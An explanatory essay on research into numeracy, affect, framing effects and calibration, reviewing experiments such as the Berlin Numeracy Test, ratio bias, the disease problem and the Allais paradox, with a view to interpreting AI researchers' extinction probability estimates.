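# Numeracy, feeling and probability judgment, and what they imply for AI researchers' extinction estimates

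## What are numeracy, affect and calibration, and how is each measured?

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, especially the percentages, proportions and probabilities that express risk. Psychologists who study judgment have measured it with short written tests since the late 1990s, and much of their work compares how high and low scorers respond to the same statistic. This comparison is relevant to surveys that ask researchers how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction. The respondents include machine learning researchers, who build AI systems, and alignment researchers, who study how to make those systems act as people intend. Some surveys widen the outcome to include a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. An extinction percentage is the probability a respondent gives to either version of the question.

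A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may be giving an estimate, as she would of the chance of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. She may also be expressing a feeling, since a one-in-ten chance of losing everybody is frightening, and a frightened person could choose a number that sounds as grave as the prospect feels. The answer can be both at once, and the figure alone doesn't show how much each contributed. The feeling a figure evokes also depends on what it describes. As Cooper and Vallée-Tourangeau (2020) point out in *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency*, 10% is good news as a pay rise and bad news as a risk of disease.

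Researchers can compare people's probability estimates with what later happens, but they mostly have to ask people what they feel. Numeracy could change people's estimates without changing their feelings, or the reverse, so numeracy, affect and calibration need separate measures.

### Tests of numeracy

Objective numeracy, or simply "numeracy", is skill at understanding and using numbers and probabilities, as measured by a test. It is narrower than mathematical skill because it excludes geometry and most of algebra, and mainly involves operations such as comparing two risks or turning a percentage into a proportion.

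For a decade, the usual measure of numeracy was an 11-item scale that Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer published in 2001 in *General performance on a numeracy scale among highly educated samples*. They tested it on 463 men and women aged 40 and over. Three of the items came from an earlier test, including one that asks how many heads to expect in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. Most of the others concern health. A typical easy item gives the chance of getting a disease as 10% and asks how many people out of 100, and then out of 1,000, would be expected to get it (10 and 100).

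Many educated people find the Lipkus items too easy. Cokely, Galesic and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring Risk Literacy*, gave them to 300 people in Berlin, most of them current or former university students. On average, participants answered 89% of the items correctly, and the top quarter got full marks. The test therefore cannot rank people within that quarter, a problem psychologists call a ceiling effect. Machine learning researchers would presumably also score at or near the maximum.

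Cokely and colleagues designed the four-item Berlin Numeracy Test to distinguish among such people. They began with 28 questions, 12 old and 16 new, and looked for a short sequence in which about half of the people who reached each question would get it right. In the computer version, a correct answer leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one, so two or three questions are enough. The Berlin participants answered 41% of the items correctly on the paper version, where everyone attempts all four.

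The item that looks hardest describes a forest where one mushroom in five is red and the rest are brown or white. Of the red mushrooms, 20% are poisonous, and of the others, 5% are. Respondents must give the probability that a poisonous mushroom is red. The easiest way to solve it is to imagine 100 mushrooms. Twenty are red, and 20% of those, or four, are poisonous. Eighty are not red, and 5% of those, also four, are poisonous. Four of the eight poisonous mushrooms are red, so the answer is 50%. Someone who answers 20% has instead given the probability that a red mushroom is poisonous.

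Still, a four-question test measures numeracy only roughly. A common measure of a test's reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which in practice runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when people's answers to different items correlate more strongly. Cokely and colleagues report an alpha of 0.59 for the paper version of their test and 0.54 for the Lipkus scale, while test designers usually hope for at least 0.7. Tests with alphas this low are adequate for comparing groups, but a one-question difference between two people's scores is weak evidence that one is more numerate than the other.

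Subjective numeracy is how good people think they are with numbers and how much they like using them. Fagerlin and colleagues developed the standard questionnaire, the eight-item Subjective Numeracy Scale, in *Measuring Numeracy without a Math Test*. Four items concern skill and four concern preference. For example, in *Understanding Health Risk Comprehension*, respondents rate from 1 to 6 how good they are at working with percentages and how often they find numerical information useful. The score is the average of the eight ratings.

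Self-ratings are attractive because nobody has to sit a maths test. In Fagerlin and colleagues' sample of 703 members of the public, self-ratings correlated with scores on the Lipkus scale at between 0.63 and 0.68, which means the two measures share less than half of their variation (40 to 46%). The gap can be far wider. *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples* cites a survey in which 70% of respondents called themselves good with numbers, but only 2% of those answered three test questions correctly. Confidence with percentages is therefore poor evidence of skill with them. A job in machine learning is better evidence of high numeracy, but it doesn't measure it.

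Numeracy also overlaps with general intelligence, so numeracy tests may just be measuring intelligence. Researchers usually check this by measuring both in the same people and testing whether numeracy still predicts their judgments after controlling for intelligence. Cokely and colleagues gave their participants a 12-item version of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a set of visual pattern puzzles that test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, and found that the Berlin test predicted understanding of everyday risks beyond what the puzzles did. *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk* (Peters, 2008) describes a simpler check, in which experimenters asked participants for their scores on the SAT, the American college entrance examination, and used these as a proxy for intelligence. The proxy is noisy because people misremember or exaggerate their scores. But the SAT also contains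 a good deal of mathematics, so controlling for it probably removes some of the effect of numeracy as well, which makes any remaining effect more credible.

### Feelings about numbers

Affect is a feeling that something is good or bad. Bateman, Dent and colleagues (2007), in *The Affect Heuristic and the Attractiveness of Simple Gambles*, treat it as a source of information. In their account, people making a judgment consult their feelings about its parts, often quickly and without noticing, instead of weighing every pro and con. Affect is less specific than emotion. Fear, anger and sadness all count as negative affect, although a frightened person and an angry one may act differently.

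*The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) defines integral affect as feeling that is part of a person's own picture of the thing being judged, and incidental affect as feeling unrelated to it, such as a passing mood. *Does Fear Increase Search Effort in More Numerate People?* (Traczyk, Lenda and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of both. Fear of losing money, which may lead a saver to compare accounts, is integral because the decision is about money. Gloom caused by bad weather is incidental to an investment decision and should not affect it.

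For the researcher who answered 10%, dread at the thought of extinction is integral affect, and irritation after a bad night's sleep is incidental affect. The distinction is about where a feeling comes from, and integral affect may or may not improve a judgment. Dread is a reasonable guide to how much someone would give to prevent a catastrophe, but a doubtful guide to how probable the catastrophe is, since being worse does not make an outcome more likely.

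Affective precision is how clear and finely graded a person's feeling about a number is, as distinct from whether the feeling is good or bad. Bateman and colleagues illustrate it by asking how good $9 is. A waiter knows immediately that a $9 tip on a $30 bill is good, but an employee who earns $2,000 a month knows that a $9 raise is not. Without such context, most people understand $9 but have no definite feeling about it. On their account, probabilities are easier to have feelings about because they have a fixed minimum and maximum, so a near-zero chance of winning a prize is plainly poor.

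Experimenters measure the direction of a feeling with rating scales. In one of Bateman and colleagues' versions, participants answered a question such as "How good or bad is $9?" by picking a point between −4 (very bad) and +4 (very good), with 0 as neutral. In another, they imagined 100 people like themselves and said how many would like or dislike the amount, and how strongly. This indirect version may spare participants the awkwardness of professing feelings about a small sum, but it measures what they think others feel.

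A rating of 0 can come from someone who is clearly indifferent or from someone with no clear feeling, so the precision of a feeling has to be measured separately. One method is to ask people how clear their feeling is. Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues did this in *Numeracy and decision making*, the 2006 experiments that most later work on numeracy and feeling builds on. Another method is to collect ratings at several probabilities and see how much they differ. Someone who reports the same fear at 1%, 10% and 50% has an imprecise feeling about probability, even if the fear is intense.

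Researchers can measure moods with longer questionnaires, such as the PANAS-X, which Traczyk and colleagues used. People report how well words such as "afraid", "frightened" and "cheerful" describe their current state. Their answers show whether they are afraid but not what they are afraid of, so experimenters who want to separate integral from incidental fear have to induce the fear themselves. Traczyk and colleagues induced incidental fear by having participants recall and write down frightening events from their own lives before an unrelated task. They induced integral fear by presenting the task itself as a choice of treatment for a disease. All of these measures rely on self-reports of feelings, which are hard to check, unlike answers on a numeracy test.

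### Framing

Wording can change how people feel about a quantity without changing the quantity itself. Attribute framing means describing one quantity in a favourable or an unfavourable form. In an example from Peters, some readers see a student's exam result as 74% correct and others see it as 26% incorrect, and they then rate the student's performance from −3 (very poor) to +3 (very good). Risky-choice framing means describing the same sure and risky options as gains or as losses. In *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk*, respondents read about either jobs gained or jobs lost, then chose between a certain and a risky deal.

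In both cases the framing effect is the difference between the groups' answers. If exam ratings averaged one point higher for "74% correct" than for "26% incorrect", the effect would be one point. Both descriptions are of the same student, so the difference can't come from her work. A 10% chance of extinction can also be described as a 90% chance of avoiding it, and the extinction surveys have used more than one wording for their questions.

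### Calibration and coherence

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 20 events a 10% probability and two of them happen, the frequency is 10%, which matches her forecasts. If six happen, the frequency is 30%, and her probabilities were far too low.

Luck makes so short a record hard to interpret. If each of those events really had a 10% chance and none influenced another, exactly two would happen in only about 29% of such sets of 20. One or three would be unremarkable. Six or more would happen in about 1% of sets, so that result would be strong evidence, though not proof, that the forecaster was poorly calibrated. Calibration is a property of a series of judgments, not of a single forecast.

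Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014) describe the standard laboratory method for measuring calibration in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*. Participants decide whether a general-knowledge statement is true or false, then state their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certainty). The experimenter subtracts the percentage of correct answers from the average confidence, so a positive score means overconfidence. Someone who is 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time scores +15 percentage points.

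When forecasts concern events, the same subtraction can make an overconfident forecaster look underconfident. The forecaster who gave 20 events a 10% chance each saw six of them, or 30%, happen, so the subtraction yields −20 points and she appears underconfident. But a 10% chance that an event will happen is a 90% chance that it will not, so her low probabilities expressed high confidence. She was right that an event would not happen only 14 times in 20, or 70%, which makes her overconfident by 20 points.

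Measured calibration also depends on the choice of questions. Winman and colleagues note the argument that experimenters have made people look overconfident by picking too many trick questions, in which a normally reliable clue points to the wrong answer. They favour drawing questions at random from a natural set. Even good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster has any insight. In a town where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every morning will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

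Coherence is a different standard, which a person's probabilities meet when they obey the rules of probability. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Another, the conjunction rule, is that two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone. In the textbook example, a short description makes a woman named Linda sound like a typical feminist. Anyone who thinks she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller has broken the conjunction rule, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. By the same rule, it is incoherent to give human extinction caused by AI before 2100 a higher probability than human extinction from any cause in that period.

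An experimenter can test coherence immediately by comparing a person's answers with each other, but can test calibration only after the outcomes are known. Coherence requires only that a person's numbers fit together according to the rules of probability, not that they match the world. The forecaster who gave each of 20 events a 10% chance of happening and a 90% chance of not happening was coherent, and she would have been just as coherent with 30% and 70%. She needed to know something about the events to choose between the two pairs.

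## Do numerate people see through the wording of a number?

A teacher may know that "74% correct" and "26% incorrect" are the same exam result and still think more highly of the student when she reads the first. Her numbers are coherent, but her opinion depends on which one she sees. Peters and colleagues expected numerate people to be less affected, since they can easily work out one figure from the other. Three of the four experiments in their 2006 paper are relevant to this prediction, and each uses a different way of presenting a number.

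### Three experiments

The exam example comes from the first experiment, which had 100 student participants, according to the British Psychological Society. They rated the performance of five psychology students, including Emily, whose score was described as either 74% correct or 26% incorrect. Participants gave better ratings when they saw percentages correct, and this framing effect was stronger among the less numerate.

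In the second experiment, participants judged how dangerous a psychiatric patient, Mr. Jones, would be after leaving hospital. According to Peters in *Numeracy and risk perception*, they read a psychologist's estimate that of every 100 patients similar to Mr. Jones, either "10%" or "10" would commit an act of violence in the first several months after discharge. The two estimates are equal, but less numerate participants gave an average risk rating of 2.5 when they read the percentage and 3.7 when they read the number of patients. The more numerate gave almost the same rating in both cases (3.9 and 3.8).

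That is a large gap for such a small change in wording, but it comes from only 46 people, about a dozen in each of the four groups. In groups that small, a few unusually anxious or relaxed participants can move the average a lot. Intelligence is a less likely explanation, because the pattern remained after Peters controlled for a proxy measure of it.

Unlike the other two experiments, the third has a right answer. Participants chose between a bowl with 9 winning red jelly beans in 100 and a bowl with 1 in 10. The smaller bowl is better, because it offers a 10% chance of winning and the larger one only 9%. Preferring the larger bowl because it has more red beans is called ratio bias. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* describes an earlier experiment by Denes-Raj and Epstein in which most participants preferred an 8-in-100 chance to a 1-in-10 chance. According to *The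 Affect Heuristic*, these people said afterwards that they knew the odds were against them but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

Peters and colleagues found that the sight of the extra beans swayed less numerate participants more. They also measured affective precision by asking participants how clear their feelings about the bowls' chances were. The more numerate reported clearer feelings, so a lack of feeling does not explain their better choices.

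### How converting a number could weaken its wording

Peters and colleagues explain the results by whether readers convert the number they are given. A numerate reader who is told that Emily got 26% of her answers wrong, which sounds rather poor, subtracts 26 from 100 and sees that Emily also got 74% correct, which sounds better. She rates Emily with both figures in mind. Another numerate reader, who is told 74% correct, does the reverse subtraction and has the same two figures, so the two readers give similar ratings. A less numerate reader considers only the figure he was given, and his rating follows the feeling it gave him.

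Most of the students could presumably have subtracted 26 from 100 if asked. On this account, what matters is whether people do it unprompted. Those who don't must base their judgment on something else, and Peters says less numerate people rely on things such as emotions, moods, and trust or distrust in experts.

The result for Mr. Jones complicates this explanation. If numerate readers had both "10%" and "10 of every 100" in mind and gave them equal weight, their ratings should have fallen about halfway between the less numerate group's two averages, at around 3.1. Instead, their ratings were close to 4 for both wordings, slightly above the less numerate group's average for the more alarming one, "10 of every 100." One possible reason is that a number of patients is easier to picture than a percentage, so once readers have thought of ten violent people, the percentage does little to calm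 them. Numerate participants were more consistent across the two wordings, but the experiment doesn't show that they were more accurate, because there is no correct rating for a 10% risk of violence.

In the jelly bean experiment, it helps to convert 1 in 10 to 10 in 100. A numerate participant can then compare 10 with 9, and the comparison may produce a clear feeling that the larger bowl is worse. That feeling supports the right choice here, but such feelings don't always do so. In the fourth experiment of 2006, numerate people found a bet more attractive when it carried a small loss. None of these experiments involved choosing between gains and losses, where even numerate professionals respond to the wording.

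Ratings and choices cannot show whether anybody converted one wording into the other. One indirect test is to make the conversion easier for everyone. "Six of the ten attempts succeeded" makes it easy to see that four failed, so if frames work because readers neglect the other figure, this format should weaken the framing effect. Barnes, Tobin and colleagues (2016), in *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims*, gave people obscure or invented scientific claims and told them how often other studies had replicated each finding. Some participants read about successes and others about failures. The results give the conversion account mixed support at best. In the experiments on attitudes, which involved 730 students and 188 other adults, counts weakened the framing effect somewhat compared with percentages. But in a further experiment, where 662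 students had to make a choice, Barnes and colleagues found no evidence that counts helped.

In their experiments, framing replication results as successes or failures affected participants' attitudes more than the replication rate itself did, even though the rates in the first experiment ranged from 9% to 84%.

### When the wording is a hint

A framing effect may not be a mistake. Barnes and colleagues present the argument, which they credit to McKenzie and Nelson and to Sher and McKenzie, that speakers choose their words for a reason and listeners can learn something from the choice. A tutor who reports that Emily got 26% wrong is probably disappointed in her, perhaps because the exam was easy or because her classmates did better, while a tutor who reports the same score as 74% correct is probably pleased. A listener who knows nothing else about the exam can sensibly take this into account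 when judging how well she did.

Barnes and colleagues describe a second way the two versions could differ. People may take a stated number to mean "at least" that number. Under that reading, Emily got at least 74% right in one version and at least 26% wrong in the other, so at most 74% right. Participants who read the sentences this way should rate Emily higher in the first version.

Neither argument justifies choosing the larger bowl of jelly beans. People could see that it held 9 winning beans in 100, and no hint from the experimenter would make that better than the smaller bowl's 10%. The case of Mr. Jones is less clear. A psychologist who writes about ten patients instead of 10% might want the reader to take the danger more seriously, but few readers would infer that from the wording.

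The objection is therefore strongest for the exam scores, where it changes what the numeracy result means. The experimenters assigned the wording without regard to Emily's merits, so it contained no real hint, and people were right to ignore it. Outside the laboratory, people who ignore the wording could miss useful information. Less numerate people may also have more reason to look for hints if they learn less from the number itself, which would fit their greater reliance on trust. In that case, numeracy would still predict a weaker framing effect, but the weaker effect wouldn't always indicate better judgment.

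### Replications

Zhu and Feldman repeated all four experiments with 860 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Their study was a registered report, meaning reviewers accepted the plan in advance. Chambers (2023), in *Assessing the replicability of specific links between numeracy and decision-making*, confirms that none of the data existed at that point. Zhu and Feldman later departed from the plan by keeping participants in the main analysis whom they had intended to exclude, but they also reported the results without those participants.

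Like Peters and colleagues, they first divided participants into a more and a less numerate group. The exam result replicated, with the less numerate group again showing the stronger framing effect. But numeracy made little difference to the size of the effect. Partial eta squared, the standard measure here, is the share of the variation in ratings that an effect accounts for, after excluding the variation explained by the other effects in the analysis. For the interaction between numeracy and wording, it was 0.01, or 1%, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.02.

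A made-up example illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose the groups are equally large and ratings within each have a standard deviation of one point. If saying "correct" instead of "incorrect" raised the less numerate group's average by 1 point and the more numerate group's by 0.6, partial eta squared would be about 0.01. An effect of this size could matter for the average of a large group, but knowing whether someone is numerate would barely help to predict how she rates Emily. The more numerate group in this example is less sensitive to the wording, but its framing effect is still more than half as large as the less numerate group's.

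The jelly bean result also replicated, with more numerate participants showing less ratio bias. Cramer's V, which measures how strongly two sets of categories go together on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). If the two numeracy groups were equal in size, the share choosing the better bowl differed between them by at most 17 percentage points. That difference is noticeable, but many people in both groups would still have made the same choice.

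Zhu and Feldman also asked participants how confident they were in their answers. More numerate people were slightly more confident about the jelly beans (a correlation of 0.15) but slightly less confident about the favourably worded exam scores (−0.11). The jelly bean result fits with Peters and colleagues' report of clearer feelings among more numerate people, though confidence in a choice is not the same as a precise feeling about a probability.

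The Mr. Jones result did not replicate in this analysis. Partial eta squared rounded to 0.00, and the upper end of its interval was 0.01. Inattentive participants are unlikely to explain this, because the same people did all the tasks. As the *Reply to PCIRR Stage 2 decision letter* points out, when some effects replicate in a sample and another does not, the problem is probably with the failed effect rather than the participants.

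It could also lie in dividing people into two groups. A split treats somebody who just missed the cut-off like somebody who got nearly everything wrong, which discards information that might reveal a small effect. When Zhu and Feldman used the full range of numeracy scores instead, they found support for all four effects, including this one. Chambers calls these analyses exploratory, so they are weaker evidence than the planned test would have been. He still regards the replication as broadly successful. An online atlas of replications, which lists no other replication of Peters and colleagues' paper, records the outcome as "mixed". Both descriptions are fair, because the framing and jelly bean effects are probably real but small, and the case for the patient effect is weak.

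Results from other studies of numeracy and framing conflict. In *The Role of Numeracy in Judgment and Decision Making*, Sobków, Jurewicz and colleagues (2025) tried to replicate eleven effects with 209 Polish speakers and did not find that numeracy significantly changed the strength of the framing effect. But their sample was probably too small to show whether it does. If the true effect is about as large as Zhu and Feldman's estimate, an experiment that split 209 people into separate groups for each wording would detect it only about three times in ten. With the 100 students in the original exam experiment, the chance would have been about one in six. Small experiments that do find an effect this weak usually exaggerate it, so the 2006 results probably overstate how much numeracy matters.

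Rowell and Bregant (2017) found no significant relationship between law students' mathematical skill and their susceptibility to framing. But the students were surprisingly good at maths, so the study may have had too few poor scorers to detect a weak relationship.

Low and high scorers can still respond differently to wording when a sample's average score is high. *Health numeracy in Japan* describes its sample as highly numerate, yet its low scorers rated an operation as riskier when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate. High scorers gave similar ratings to both. The low scorers' result is odd, because "survival" is the more pleasant word. Perhaps some of them saw a large percentage and took it for a large risk. If so, the wording misled them because they misunderstood the number, not because of the feeling that goes with "survival" or "death".

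### Does training people in arithmetic help?

All of these studies compared people who already differed in numeracy, and who may also have differed in education, patience and interest in the task. Someone who reads carefully will probably do better on a numeracy test and may also notice that 26% incorrect means 74% correct, so numeracy could predict smaller framing effects without causing them. Controlling for intelligence removes one rival explanation but leaves the others. A better test is to make some people more numerate and see whether their judgments change.

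Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021), in *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, tried this with an online training programme. On six different days, participants spent 20 to 30 minutes watching numbers or groups of dots move across the screen and quickly estimating their sum or difference. The task became harder when they answered correctly and easier when they made mistakes. A control group practised remembering sequences of squares on a grid. The experimenters told both groups they were practising skills related to mathematical ability, so that their expectations would be similar. The main comparison was between 259 people who finished the arithmetic training and 62 who finished the memory training.

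The arithmetic training did not make people better at exact arithmetic, but it did seem to improve their scores on a seven-question numeracy test. The trained participants averaged about 3.9 correct answers and the control group 3.4. This difference is small, and participants took the test only after the training, so their earlier numeracy scores are unknown. However, the two groups had started with similar arithmetic scores, which makes it less likely that the trained group was already better with numbers.

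Chesney and colleagues then looked for changes in judgment. In one task, participants estimated the chance that someone would steal something from them, that someone would break into their home and steal something, and that nobody would steal anything. They gave each estimate for the next year and for the next five years. Coherent answers could not, for example, give theft a lower chance over five years than over one. The trained participants gave more coherent answers, but the evidence is not strong. The difference was statistically significant under one scoring method (p = 0.021) and just short of significance under the other (p = 0.070).

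Participants also rated a student described as getting either 80% correct or 20% incorrect, but this task could not show whether training reduces framing effects. More numerate participants were no less sensitive to the wording, so Chesney and colleagues had no relationship between numeracy and framing to test for causation. Even if numeracy does make people less sensitive to wording, a gain of half a question would probably change their ratings too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

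## Why do numerate professionals still choose differently when gains are described as losses?

Rating a student's exam involves one number and no risk. Many decisions are harder because they require choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble. The wording of such choices influences even people who work with numbers for a living.

### The disease problem

Psychologists usually study this with the disease problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Officials expect an unusual disease to kill 600 people and have two programmes for fighting it, one safe and one risky. Some participants read that the safe programme will save 200 people for certain, while the risky one has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read that 400 people will die under the safe programme, while under the risky one there is a one-third chance that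 nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

A programme's expected value is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The risky programme saves 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200 people on average, the same number as the safe one. In the version about deaths, 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 600 = 400 people die on average under the risky programme, also the same number as under the safe one. If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the two versions describe the same pair of programmes.

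Either programme can be a reasonable choice. Someone who can't bear the thought of losing everybody may prefer the safe one, but she should then prefer it in both versions. According to Data Colada, a blog about behavioural research, 72% of Tversky and Kahneman's participants chose the safe programme when they read about lives saved, and 22% did when they read about deaths. That gap suggests that at least half of the participants would have chosen differently if they had read the other version.

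Kahneman and Tversky explained the switch with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before. The word "saved" suggests a starting point at which all 600 are dead. Saving 600 then feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. The word "die" suggests a starting point at which everyone is alive. Losing 600 then feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so people prefer a two-thirds chance of losing all 600 to losing 400 for certain. This explanation doesn't require a mistake in arithmetic, which is one reason to doubt that numeracy would prevent the effect.

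### How numerate people arrive at their choice

In *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, Peters and Levin (2008) gave 108 marketing students the disease problem and four similar ones, about a bankrupt company's shares, a wildfire, a drought and lost medical benefits. Each student read all five described as gains or all five described as losses, and rated each choice from 1 (much prefer the safe option) to 7 (much prefer the gamble). The students later rated every option separately, from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good).

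Three of the problems produced a clear framing effect. On these, the less numerate group's average preference was 2.92 for gains and 4.21 for losses, an effect of 1.29 points. The more numerate group's was 3.11 for gains and 4.11 for losses, an effect of 1.00 point. The difference between the two effects fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), so numeracy reduced the framing effect only slightly, if at all.

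The separate ratings suggest that the groups arrived at these similar choices in different ways. Less numerate students rated the safe option 0.73 when it was described as a gain and −0.54 when it was described as a loss. More numerate students rated it 0.35 and −0.05, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This fits the results for exam scores, where more numerate people also responded less to the wording of a single quantity. But across all five problems, the more numerate students found the gamble more attractive when it was described in terms of losses (0.17) than gains (−0.44), and the less numerate did not. So the wording seems to have affected the more numerate students partly through their opinion of the gamble.

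Numerate students' choices also followed their ratings more closely. Peters and Levin subtracted each student's rating of the safe option from her rating of the gamble and correlated the difference with her preference. The correlation averaged 0.45 among the more numerate and 0.09 among the less numerate. After they allowed for the ratings, the wording still shifted preferences by about 1.3 points among the less numerate and about 0.6 among the more numerate.

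Peters and Levin conclude that numerate people evaluate both options and combine the results, while less numerate people respond more directly to the wording. They acknowledge another possible explanation. Everyone chose before rating the separate options, so numerate students may have been better at giving ratings that matched their choices.

### Accountants and students

These were students, and the more numerate of them were those who got 10 or 11 questions right on the easy Lipkus test. In *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) studied people with a stronger claim to be good with numbers. They compared 259 certified public accountants, who had been in practice for 11 years on average, with 648 college students.

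Each participant answered the disease problem and a problem about a company facing a $300,000 pollution fine, with one described as gains and the other as losses. In the gain version of the business problem, the company could save $100,000 for certain or take a one-third chance of saving the full $300,000. In the loss version, it could pay $200,000 for certain or take a two-thirds chance of paying the full $300,000. All four options have an expected cost of $200,000.

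Participants also faced two choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. In the first, they could have $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they could have an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. Removing the same thing from both shouldn't change which one a person prefers, so a consistent person takes either the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. People commonly take the certain million and then the 10% chance of $5 million, an inconsistency known as the Allais paradox.

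The table gives the share of each group that chose the riskier option.

| Choice | Students | Accountants |
|---|---|---|
| Disease or business problem, gains | 30% | 42% |
| Disease or business problem, losses | 65% | 78% |
| Allais, with a certain $1 million on offer | 54% | 55% |
| Allais, with two gambles | 90% | 85% |

Accountants took more risks than students in the disease and business problems, but the wording shifted both groups' choices by almost the same amount, 36 percentage points for accountants and 35 for students. Both groups showed a somewhat smaller framing effect in the business problem than in the disease problem, but the reduction was no larger for accountants, so familiar subject matter gave them no special protection. Accountants were also slightly more confident in these choices than students.

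About half of the accountants (49%) chose the safe option both times or the gamble both times. Of the rest, 113 chose the safe option for gains and the gamble for losses, while only 20 did the opposite. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this shift, because it would have produced roughly equal numbers of each.

The accountants' Allais choices are harder to defend, because here a calculation favours one option. In the first choice, the gamble is worth $1.39 million on average, $390,000 more than the certain million. In the second, the riskier option is worth $500,000 on average and the safer one $110,000, again a difference of $390,000. Yet the share of accountants who took the riskier option was 30 percentage points higher in the second choice, where neither option was certain.

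### Does reflection help?

A common explanation of such biases, the corrective version of dual-process theory, is that quick intuition supplies an answer and slower deliberation sometimes checks and corrects it. If so, people who calculate well and stop to check should be less biased.

The cognitive reflection test measures the habit of checking one's first answer. It has three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to find the price of the ball. The right answer is five cents. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

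Reyna and colleagues gave all their participants this test. The framing effect was 19 percentage points among students who got every question wrong and 44 points among those who got every question right, the opposite of what the corrective view predicts. The accountants showed no steady trend. Their effect was 33 points for those with no right answers, 30 for those with one, 56 for those with two and 25 for those with three. The most reflective accountants did show the smallest effect, as the corrective view would predict, but each group had only about 50 to 80 people, and the jump to 56 points makes the pattern hard to trust. In both samples, people at every score showed a framing effect and the Allais paradox.

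Reyna and colleagues did not give the accountants a numeracy test. They inferred that the accountants were highly numerate from the profession's training and from tests that Peters and others gave to accountants in a 2019 study of bets. The inference is reasonable, but the students may have been nearly as numerate. About a third of each group got full marks on the cognitive reflection test, which also draws on numerical skill, compared with 17% of people in 35 earlier studies. The results are therefore good evidence that numerate people show framing effects, but weak evidence about whether more numeracy makes the effects larger or smaller.

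Reyna and colleagues also did not preregister the study by publishing their planned analyses in advance. This matters little for the main framing effect, which is very large and which many other experimenters have found, but more for the relationship with cognitive reflection, which depends on comparing many small groups.

### Can numeracy make the effect larger?

The survey in *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk* measured numeracy in 2,813 American adults. It took place on 27 May 2023, while Congress was preparing to vote on a deal to raise the government's debt limit. Respondents imagined that raising the limit would affect 6 million jobs. Half chose between preserving 2 million jobs for certain and a one-third chance of preserving all 6 million. The other half chose between losing 4 million jobs for certain and a two-thirds chance of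 losing all 6 million.

The researchers split respondents into a more and a less numerate group, then estimated each group's choices after adjusting for education, income, political knowledge and other traits. Among the more numerate, the estimated probability of choosing the gamble over the safe deal was 0.28 when the deals were described as jobs preserved and 0.63 when they were described as jobs lost, a difference of 35 percentage points. Among the less numerate, the probabilities were 0.37 and 0.56, a difference of 19 points. The estimated framing effect was therefore nearly twice as large in the more numerate group.

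Part of this gap may come from inattention. People who don't follow the question and pick at random will choose each deal about half the time whatever the wording, so a group that includes them looks less susceptible to framing than it is. The less numerate group's probabilities are closer to 0.5, which fits this explanation. The researchers excluded 650 people who failed an attention check, but one check won't catch everyone who guesses. The same problem could explain why students who got every cognitive reflection question wrong showed the smallest effect in the accountants study.

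Random answers do not explain everything, however. The survey also measured need for cognition, which is how much people enjoy effortful thinking. In the version about job losses, as need for cognition went from the bottom of the scale to the top, gambling rose from 0.51 to 0.74 among numerate people and fell from 0.76 to 0.37 among the less numerate. The numerate people who most enjoyed thinking gambled the most, the opposite of what we would expect if numerate people gambled on losses only when they failed to think. The version about gains showed no such pattern.

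Peters and Levin's results tend in the opposite direction, and the two studies may disagree partly because they divided the groups at different scores. A student who answered 8 or 9 of the 11 questions correctly counted as less numerate in Peters and Levin's sample but would have counted as numerate in the survey, where the median score was 7. Perhaps people need some numeracy to understand the problem at all, and more of it then makes little difference. No study has tested this directly, but it would fit the similar results for accountants and high-scoring students.

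### Some saved or none saved

Reyna and colleagues explain their results with fuzzy-trace theory. It holds that people store both the exact figures and one or more simple versions of what they mean, called gist. People then tend to choose using the simplest gist that distinguishes the options, even when they can do the arithmetic.

In the disease problem, both programmes save 200 people on average, so the exact figures give no reason to prefer either. Comparing more with less doesn't settle the choice either, because the gamble offers a better outcome with a lower probability. Comparing some with none does. When the problem is about lives saved, the safe programme means that some people are saved, while the gamble means that either some or none are. Saving some is better than saving none, so people choose the safe programme. When the problem is about deaths, the safe programme means that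 some people die, while the gamble means that either some or none do. No deaths is better than some, so people gamble. An accountant may see sooner that the averages are equal, but she still has to choose, and the distinction between some and none is as clear to her as to anyone else.

Fuzzy-trace theory explains the Allais paradox in the same way. In the first choice, the certain million means getting something and the gamble means possibly getting nothing. In the second choice, both options may pay nothing, so this distinction no longer separates them. People then tend to choose the gamble for $5 million, because $5 million looks clearly better than $1 million while 10% and 11% look much the same.

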